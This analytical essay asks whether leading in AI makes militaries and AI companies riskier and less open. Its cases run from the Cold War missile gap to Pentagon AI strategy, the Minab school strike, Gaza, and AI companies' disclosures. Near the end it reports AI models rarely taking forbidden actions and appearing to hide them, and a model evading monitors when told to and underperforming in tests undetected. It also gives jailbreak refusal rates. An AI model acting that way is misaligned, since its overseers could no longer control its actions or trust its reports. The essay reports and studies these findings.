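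In 1957 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1961. In 1961 it had four, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Kaplan gave the forecast as several hundred in one passage and about 200 in another.

The historian Tim Naftali told the same panel that Khrushchev had chosen to be behind. In late 1959 he decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumer goods and wait several years for better missiles. He bluffed because he feared the United States would take advantage of his weakness in the meantime. He also had a spy on the Joint Chiefs' staff who could tell him what American intelligence believed.

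The bluff backfired by helping Kennedy campaign for more missiles. His administration then sped up production of the submarine-launched Polaris and expanded production of the land-based Minuteman. But the bluff can't explain the whole build-up, because Kennedy's officials soon learned that the missile gap was false. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that they knew by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead.

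They still chose to build 1,000 Minutemen. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force had first wanted several thousand, partly because it saw the Navy getting ahead with Polaris. So rivalry between the American services also drove the build-up.

### The Gilpatric speech

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told an audience of businessmen how strong the United States really was, saying it had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons of all kinds. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts, including his claim that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

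Green and Long's conditions explain why this secret was easy to give up, since bombers and missiles work just as well after an adversary learns about them. The reconnaissance satellites that had helped disprove the missile gap were much more sensitive, and Gilpatric only hinted at them. Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

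Gilpatric later said that the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would stand firm over Berlin, and to persuade European allies to spend more on conventional forces. He thought it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. It is harder to credit the speech with calming the Berlin crisis, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement four days earlier, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a week after the speech.

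### Did the speech lead to Cuba?

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. According to Weapons and Warfare, the plan was for 24 launchers for R-12 missiles, which could reach Washington and New York, and 16 for R-14s, which could reach most of the United States. The 40 launchers were ten times the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. This was a quick way to narrow the gap with the United States using missiles the Soviet Union already knew how to build.

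Gilpatric's speech arguably helped cause this. While the Americans believed in Soviet superiority, Khrushchev could get some of the benefits of a large arsenal without paying for one. After the speech he could not, and he tried something much riskier. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the speech, accepts part of the blame. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his memoir that appeared online in 2022, he writes of "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

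But Khrushchev had other reasons. An American-backed force had invaded Cuba in April 1961, and he said he wanted to prevent another invasion. The United States had also placed missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* points out that the myth of the missile gap had contributed to the American deployment of missiles in Europe. Soviet bluffing may therefore have led to the Cuban crisis in another way, by helping to create a nearby threat that Khrushchev wanted to counter.

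Khrushchev also already knew he was weaker, and learned from the speech only that Washington knew it too and was ready to say so. Without the speech, the American build-up would still have left him further behind each year. The speech probably made his position more urgent and humiliating, but we can't tell whether he would have sent missiles to Cuba without it. The episode is reasonable evidence that showing a lead can push a weaker rival into taking risks, but it gives little support to the idea that keeping quiet would have been safer.

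Khrushchev had a good reason to hide the missiles in Cuba until they were ready. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of a model built with Alexandre Debs, argues that a state provokes a preventive attack if it openly starts a build-up large enough to change the balance of power. Knowing this, the state doesn't start one openly, but it may take the chance if it can hide the work. American aircraft photographed the Cuban sites before they were complete, while bombing them was still an option.

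### What would a leader in AI hide?

Green and Long's evidence comes from the Cold War, so applying it to AI is a matter of deduction.

Software exploits, which are ways to attack through a particular flaw, are much like CANOPY WING. The victim can often repair the flaw quickly once it knows about it, so an attacker has a strong reason to hide the exploit. But AI could make exploits easy to replace. If a leader's models found new flaws every week, the leader could use up one exploit as a demonstration and have plenty left. A state with only three good exploits would be foolish to do that. A bigger lead could therefore make a state a little more open about its exploits, at least about its general capabilities.

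Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also worth hiding because anyone who steals them has the model. Green and Long's two conditions are mostly about countermeasures. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) took up the separate risk that technology spreads in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long. A leader can lock up its weights, but if it lets others use the model, they can still distill it. A laggard has less reason to worry about this, since fewer people want to copy a worse model.

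Drones are more like bombers. A large force can deter a rival simply because the rival knows it exists, and it would be hard to train thousands of drones in secret. The software that recognises targets and the radio links that an enemy might jam are easier to hide. But displays of hardware can mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their weapons on deck, while American ships kept better missiles hidden inside the hull. A country that leads in AI software could similarly look weaker than a rival that displays more drones.

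A government may want to show off its data centres as a sign of strength. It can't easily hide the buildings anyway, though it can hide what runs inside them. In the 1950s, analysts estimated Soviet bomber production partly from factory floor space, and they got it badly wrong. Someone who judges a rival's military AI by the size of its data centres could make a similar mistake.

AI for planning and intelligence is the hardest to show convincingly. Suppose a general staff has a system that predicts its rival's moves. If the staff announces this, the rival has no reason to believe the claim. The staff could release one of the predictions as proof, much as the Reagan administration released the radio messages, but the rival might then work out where the data came from and cut it off. The leader will most likely hide the system and get no deterrence from it.

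The leader could also prove its capability by using it. Fearon thinks a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. A cyberattack or a short campaign against a weak neighbour would be a more limited and more tempting demonstration. So an AI capability that is hard to display could increase the risk of coercion, even if the government that has it would rather be open about it.

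Openness would not remove every danger either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to his other explanation for war, which is that states can't trust each other to keep a bargain. A rival may be afraid because it knows exactly how strong the leader is about to become.

### Is it the lead or the capability?

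The Cold War cases suggest that secrecy depends more on the capability than on which state is ahead. The United States hid some of its advantages and advertised others, depending mostly on what the Soviet Union could do with the information. States that were behind, or looked it, also kept secrets. Japan hid its strength in 1904, and the Soviet Union hid its weakness in the 1950s.

The sample of cases is small, and nearly all of Green and Long's examples are American. Historians also can't study secrets that never came out, so the record probably makes governments look more open than they were.

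Being ahead could still affect how much a state hides. A leader has less need to bluff, which favors openness, but more to lose if rivals copy its systems, which favors secrecy. Armed forces are also relying more on software, which is easier to hide than bombers. The leader in AI would have more of this software, and so more to hide, even if it was as open about each system as its rival. To the rival, this would look the same as a leader becoming secretive because it is ahead. Telling the two apart would require comparing how openly leaders and laggards treat the same kind of system.

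## Have the militaries ahead in AI become more tolerant of risk and less open?

The United States has the best claim to a lead in military AI. Since early 2025, its civilian leaders have stated in writing that they accept more risk, and they have cut offices that used to catch mistakes. This fits the worry that a lead in AI makes militaries more tolerant of risk and less open, but the same period brought a new administration and a war with Iran, and either could have caused these changes without an AI lead.

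### What the American strategy asks for

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's second official name since September 2025. He writes that the American military already leads its adversaries in adopting AI and must build on that lead. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

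It isn't clear what he means by alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what its makers intend, which would make this an acceptance of development risk. Officials also use it for getting every office to agree before anyone acts, and the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department adopts new tools. His orders are clearer:

1. New AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and the department should favour suppliers that can manage this.
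2. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas such as testing, certification and contracting, and weigh risks as if the country were at war.
3. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a law.
4. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth wants monthly figures on how fast projects deploy, and measures of how much people use the systems and how much the systems help. The unclassified text does not require counts of errors, malfunctions or civilian deaths. In a speech that Air University reported, he said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks". He means the danger that a check delays a weapon, which is almost the reverse of what the term means here.

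Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, argues that the department has used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano. Delay can be dangerous, because a soldier can die if a useful tool arrives late, and a new model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. But testers who get a new model every few months have little time to learn how each one fails.

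The government announced all this openly. In the Department of War's press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, officials promised to extend the American lead. A Chinese officer can read the whole strategy except for some classified annexes. Here the United States has been quite frank about how much risk it will take.

### Fewer testers

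The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation gives Congress and the defense secretary a second opinion on whether weapons work. In a memo of May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader (Defense News, 2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

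Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, but the armed services still test their own weapons. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse, though safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

A year later, congressional auditors found in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had streamlined some work but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. That is an average of just under two programmes per staff member before the cuts and nearly four after, though not all staff oversee programmes. Some staff had to cover fields outside their expertise. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to have undocumented shortcomings when they reached troops.

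An undocumented fault matters for the worry's first two links because it puts troops at greater risk and deprives outsiders of a record they might have seen. But the auditors looked at weapons in general, so we can't tell from their findings how many AI systems have escaped scrutiny.

### The people who counted civilian deaths

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, record and respond to civilian deaths. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that 7 of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. Progress had already been slow under the previous administration. Hiring was difficult, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action.

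That February, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supplied commanders with expertise. In March, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan) reported that staff had heard their offices would close. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. By June the Army had folded it into other offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). One official quoted there called this streamlining, and another called it "strategic sidelining".

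As of April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The steering committee no longer met, specialists had left, and the Army had stopped paying for a civilian harm database due in October 2025.

The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy partly agreed but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top officers, maintained that the department still met its legal duties. Shortly after the war with Iran began, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that he said interfere with winning, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

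Losing the database also makes the armed forces less open, even if nobody intends to hide anything. In May 2026 the commander of the war said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped do this. The centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work while cutting most of its staff, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

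### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits.

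Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept. When it refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might let a foreign adversary into American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. A related case continued in Washington.

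The Pentagon said it didn't want the two disputed uses, so the episode isn't good evidence that it was about to build riskier weapons. It is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer outsiders able to refuse it.

An AI lead may have helped modestly here, because the United States has several companies with frontier models and could threaten to drop one without losing access to the technology. A country with only one good supplier would have had to accommodate that supplier more.

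### A school in Minab

The United States attacked Iran the next day, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to find the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, a program made by the company Palantir, combines many sources of intelligence for commanders.

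The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156. AP (2026) noted in early July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

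The evidence that the United States struck the school is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. The building was also clearly a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

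The reasons for the mistake are less certain. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation, who described it to reporters as a series of small failures:

1. The main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst had reportedly noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to it.
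2. Staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommendation for the first day.
3. Maven condensed into minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.
4. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this.
5. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

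Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. On the officials' account, this is at least partly right. The false listing was years older than the attack, and American planners made a similar mistake without AI when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Maven seems to have sped up the process and led people to believe that the software had already done the checking, which looks like automation bias.

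Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In Minab the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, so better image recognition might not have saved the school.

Preparing targets faster can cause more errors in total even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one listing in 200 is badly out of date. A staff that prepares 100 targets has a somewhat better than even chance of including none of these, but one that prepares 1,000 should expect to include about five. Reviewers would have to become much more accurate to keep the number of mistakes from growing.

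Three sources told CNN that superiors ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the fault lies more with commanders than with anyone's trust in software.

The United States chose when to start the war, so it probably could have spent another week on the target list. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran before it could respond, which left less time to check targets. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that looks for reasons to reject a target, and one person familiar with it said it had already caught some anomalies. Under the rival claim, a side with a secure lead has room to take this kind of precaution, but here the precaution came after the deaths.

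### What officials disclosed, and when

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, but the administration at first suggested that Iran was to blame. On March 11, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed reports of a preliminary American finding that the United States was responsible. Two days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes him promising to share the truth "when we have it".

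KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages by June 19. About a week later Trump said, "I don't think it was us." On July 14 he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In late September, almost seven months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published the report, and the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

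The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians, although Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city that day. The mission also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

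"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The mission says the United States acted, without proper verification, on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the Pentagon's investigators blame an old listing of the school that nobody corrected. Both may be true, in which case the military would need to check tips more carefully and also keep its lists up to date. The unpublished report could show how much each failure contributed.

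Outsiders still know a great deal about Minab from missile fragments, satellite images and officials who talked to reporters. The U.S. government has disclosed very little, but the country remains fairly transparent in the sense used here, because outsiders can observe and check much of what the government doesn't admit.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel is far ahead of Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, in AI, though it does not lead the world. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

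The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. This figure came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, after which the army approved wide use of the system. If the rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks.

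The error rate counts only people whom the army misidentified, not relatives and neighbours who died when it attacked a correctly identified militant at home. The officers said the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. Both sides agree that a computer system helped with targeting, but they disagree about how much anyone checked its results. Neither has released records that would let outsiders decide who is right, and six officers' accounts can't show how typical their experience was of the whole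 army.

Israel's lead in AI probably did not cause it to accept these risks. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli commanders loosened their rules within hours of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, letting officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. When the rules changed, Israel was no further ahead of Hamas in AI than it had been the day before, but Hamas-led attackers had just killed around 1,200 people in Israel.

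But AI may still explain how the army used its new freedom. Looser rules lead to more deaths if there are more targets to apply them to, and the officers said Lavender produced many more targets than analysts could have found by hand.

### Was the American lead the cause?

The timing of the American changes is evidence that the lead in AI was not their main cause. The United States was also ahead under President Joe Biden, whose administration built up the civilian-harm staff after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. The Trump administration began dismantling that staff within weeks of taking office. Since both administrations had the lead, the change of government explains the reversal much better.

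Hegseth's views also predate the AI strategy. As a television presenter in 2019, he lobbied for clemency for soldiers accused or convicted of war crimes. The offices he cut dealt with every kind of weapon, not only those that use AI.

The war can't explain most of the changes, because the main cuts came nine months to a year before it began, and the AI strategy came seven weeks before. The war does help explain what happened at Minab, where staff had to finish a huge list quickly.

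Fear of losing the lead is harder to rule out. Hegseth justifies haste by describing a race that the United States must keep winning, although the strategy's unclassified text never names China. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that can see its rival close behind cuts corners out of this fear, and would become more careful if the gap grew. If Hegseth means what he writes, the strategy is evidence about a country whose lead is insecure, and we can learn little from it about how one with a secure lead would behave.

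But politicians have a reason to talk about a race even if they aren't worried, because it makes objections sound like help for the enemy. If fear is the reason for haste, the Pentagon should give testing more time after a large and widely recognised increase in its lead. So far there has been no clear case of this.

A technological advantage can also increase operational risk in a simpler way, without making the leader bolder or more frightened. Maven let Central Command prepare a very large attack in less time, and commanders used the time saved to hit more targets rather than to check them. Israel seems to have made a similar choice with Lavender. Any army with such tools could do this, whether or not it was ahead of its main rival, so this risk depends on the capability and how commanders use it.

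As for coercive risk, there is no public evidence that the United States attacked Iran because it led in AI. American aircraft had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States had overwhelming conventional superiority. The low risk to American forces, as with drones in earlier wars, may have mattered more than the lead in AI.

### Russia and Ukraine without a lead

Being ahead in AI may not be what makes armed forces careless and secretive. Russia trails the United States and China badly in computing power and models, yet a fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly carried out a fatal strike in July 2026, with no person making the final decision. Such reports are hard to verify because wreckage may show what a drone's computer could do but not whether a pilot was in control at the time.

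Such weapons would help Russia because Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can find its own target doesn't need the link. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that used AI to search for targets and carried a computer built around an American Nvidia chip. So an army can take this risk with fairly modest technology bought abroad.

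Russia also accepts great harm to civilians without AI. In May 2025 a United Nations commission concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity in the Kherson region by attacking civilians with short-range drones, whose pilots could see the victims on video. Keeping a person in control prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't protect civilians from an operator who intends to kill them.

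Russia has disclosed much less about its war in Ukraine than the United States has about its war with Iran, even though Russia is behind in military AI. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what the authorities consider false information about its army, with sentences of up to 15 years. That September its defence minister said 5,937 soldiers had died in Ukraine, and the ministry published no new total for years afterwards.

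Ukraine is also behind in AI and has even stronger reasons to hurry, since it is fighting for its survival. But some of its drone makers are wary of automatic targeting. One Ukrainian told Air Force Times that it would hit less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He might well change his mind if the technology improved.

### What China lets others see

China is the most important comparison, and the one outsiders know least about. The Chinese army has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no modern record of mistaken strikes to compare with Minab or Gaza, and its caution in using AI weapons is unknown. It also does not publish anything like the audits that revealed the American cuts. A mistake like Minab could remain secret if it happened on a Chinese test range, and a Chinese general who shut down a testing office would not have to explain the decision to an independent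 legislature.

From 1998 China published a general defence white paper about every two years, but after the one in 2019 at least six years passed without another. China was closing the gap with the United States in AI models for much of that time, but that may not be why it published less. Chinese military secrecy is much older than modern AI, and the government was also tightening its control of information in many other areas.

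Comparing the United States and China can easily mislead, because the evidence of American carelessness exists largely because the United States is more open. Inspectors, auditors, members of Congress and reporters all produced parts of it. The number of published failures mostly reflects how much each country publishes, so an observer who relied on it would conclude that the United States takes far more risks than China.

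A fairer comparison is between each country's openness now and its openness before. By that measure the United States has become less open, moving closer to China, at least in what the government itself records and admits. The two have also come closer on international commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, the United States endorsed a statement of principles for responsible use and China did not. When governments met again in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the declaration.

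## Do leading AI companies take more risks and disclose less?

An AI company can have something close to a weapon before any army does. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Armed forces, banks and power companies run many of the same programs as everyone else, so anyone with unrestricted access to the model might have found a way into many of them.

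In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos, Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release the model to the public, because the same skills help defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

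A private company was therefore deciding who could repair their software first. Rivals get some of the benefit, since people in China also use Apple and Microsoft products. But a Chinese power company can't search its own code with the model unless Anthropic gives it access. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, so a Chinese general could reasonably suspect that American officials had learned something useful from it.

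### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages about a model that most people couldn't use. It admitted that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly forbidden actions, and had even more rarely seemed to hide them. It also admitted finding mistakes late in its safety testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It revealed much less about how it made the model, and described the training data only briefly, as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

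Anthropic still sold access to partners under the restriction. After a first $100 million in free credits, it charged them $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the company was right to give the software industry time to prepare.

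OpenAI gave wider access to a different model that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that the company extended a programme for vetted users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave those in the top tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. A company that is behind might loosen its rules to win customers, but it may also have less reason for strict rules if its model is less capable at hacking. We can't tell from these two releases which reason applied.

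By September OpenAI was in a position more like Anthropic's. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber tools. The rest of the model went on general sale, first to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

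Anthropic had already adopted the same arrangement in June, when it released one new model in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, to a few trusted partners.

This arrangement depends on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a refusal rate above 90 percent protects less well against attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for abuse and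 stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also published unfavourable findings about its model Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes did, and it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. OpenAI added that Astra was otherwise less likely to break safety rules than the older model.

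In both cases the company publicly described what its model could do but withheld the dangerous functions and the details of how it made the model. Green and Long found a similar pattern in the Cold War, when the United States publicized some capabilities but hid how they worked. A rival military would know that the capability exists but would have few ways to study it.

### Do the leaders disclose less than everyone else?

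Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what a company could disclose about its main model, from the sources of its training data to its effects on the economy. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and compiled the information for six that didn't, including Anthropic. They then scored each company and let it respond.

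The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies with the most advanced models are more open than some competitors but less open than others, so how advanced a company's models are is a poor guide to its score. None of the companies in the top group makes the most advanced models, which fits the worry that leaders disclose less. But most of the companies in the bottom group weren't leading either, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) scored below the average even though anyone can download their models.

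The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much company disclosure declined. The researchers scored four companies for the first time in 2025, and those four averaged 21.5. Without them the average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop. The researchers also changed the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several became harder to meet. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

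The largest drops were at companies behind the leaders. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. OpenAI's history also counts against the idea that a lead makes a company secretive, because its ranking fell as its lead shrank. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, OpenAI had the second-highest score of the six companies that the researchers have scored every year. By 2025 it had much closer competition and was in the bottom two. This fits better with the idea that companies hide more when they fear losing their lead, but evidence from one company, based on a changing set of indicators, isn't conclusive.

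What companies sell seems to explain more. The four that mainly serve other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. A bank buying an AI model may ask where the training data came from, while someone who wants help with an essay probably won't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry.

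The index is a rough measure of the transparency that matters to a rival military. A company can gain points for describing its carbon emissions or its data workers' pay, which would not help anyone judge whether an attack was coming. But the companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power, which a foreign government would want to know about to estimate their next models. The scores also date from December 2025, before either company had announced a model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview or Astra.

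### The models outsiders don't see

An index of flagship models gives little information about internal deployment, a company's own use of an AI system before or without releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before it published the system card. Because it was worried about damage to its own systems, the company spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before giving it to staff widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. It found some of the problems in its safety process after staff had begun using the model. The riskiest weeks may therefore come before outsiders have anything to examine.

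METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was able to study this hidden period unusually closely. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that they had access to results from three unreleased models. The oldest had finished training in July and was still unreleased at least three months later, when METR published its findings on November 5.

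METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It thought about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in the research, but was much less sure of that number.

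METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi calls this difference important. He thinks the internal models show that the change of pace has lasted, whereas someone looking only at public models could argue that there was just a single jump, at Mythos.

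However, the two numbers are fairly close. METR's confidence interval for the 1.9 figure, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's published figure. A foreign analyst who read the Haiku card would have had a fairly good idea of how fast Anthropic was progressing, though not of what its newest models could do.

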